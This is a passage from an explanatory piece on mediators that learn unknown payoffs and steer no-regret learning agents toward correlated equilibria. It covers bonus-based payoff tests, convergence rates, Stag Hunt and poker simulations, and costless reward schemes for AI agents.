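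This simple scheme requires knowing the payoffs. Yorulmaz and Başar assume that the mediator doesn't know them and sees only how each round ends. The mediator estimates the differences between a player's payoffs by offering the player a bonus for choosing a particular action. If the player chooses that action in at least three quarters of the rounds, the bonus roughly covers what the player gives up, and if the player chooses it in at most a quarter, the bonus is too small. Repeated tests narrow down each difference, and halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

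The mediator alternates these tests with rounds of advice. It aims for the *extensive-form correlated equilibrium* it most prefers. In such an equilibrium, the mediator draws a complete plan in advance but reveals each recommendation only when the player has to act. The draw can't depend on chance events, such as which cards the players will receive, so the concept is narrower than a multistage BCE.

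Players receive a small bonus when everybody obeys the mediator, and a large payment if they obey while somebody else doesn't. The theorem shows that, with high probability, average play approaches what the mediator wants and average payments shrink towards zero.

However, the bound on the payments shrinks slowly. It is proportional to T^(−1/8) after T rounds, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes at least 256 times as many rounds. For two players and 50,000 rounds, the formulas give a bonus of about 0.26 per round and a compensation payment of about 62, in games whose own payoffs never exceed 1. The mediator would also spend about 3,300 of the rounds on tests.

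In simulations of the Stag Hunt and a small version of poker, average payments and the gap to the best equilibrium both fell over time. In the Stag Hunt, the players began to follow the mediator's recommendations almost immediately, and most of the delay came from the mediator working out what to recommend. These players were standard no-regret algorithms, not language models.

The method doesn't require knowing the players' beliefs, but it assumes that the players have no regret in the long run. It also assumes that they learn separately in each situation that the mediator labels as different, so that what happens during the tests doesn't affect how they respond to advice. An agent that planned ahead might refuse a large enough bonus in the hope of a larger one later.

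A developer may be able to reward agents much more easily than a market regulator can. Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewards for AI agents can be as large as the designer likes and need not cost any money. They show that such rewards let a designer bring about any outcome if the agents' beliefs about each other differ enough from one type to another. The designer asks each agent to report on the others and scores the reports for accuracy. But this scheme depends on the details of the agents' higher-order beliefs, which researchers still know little about.
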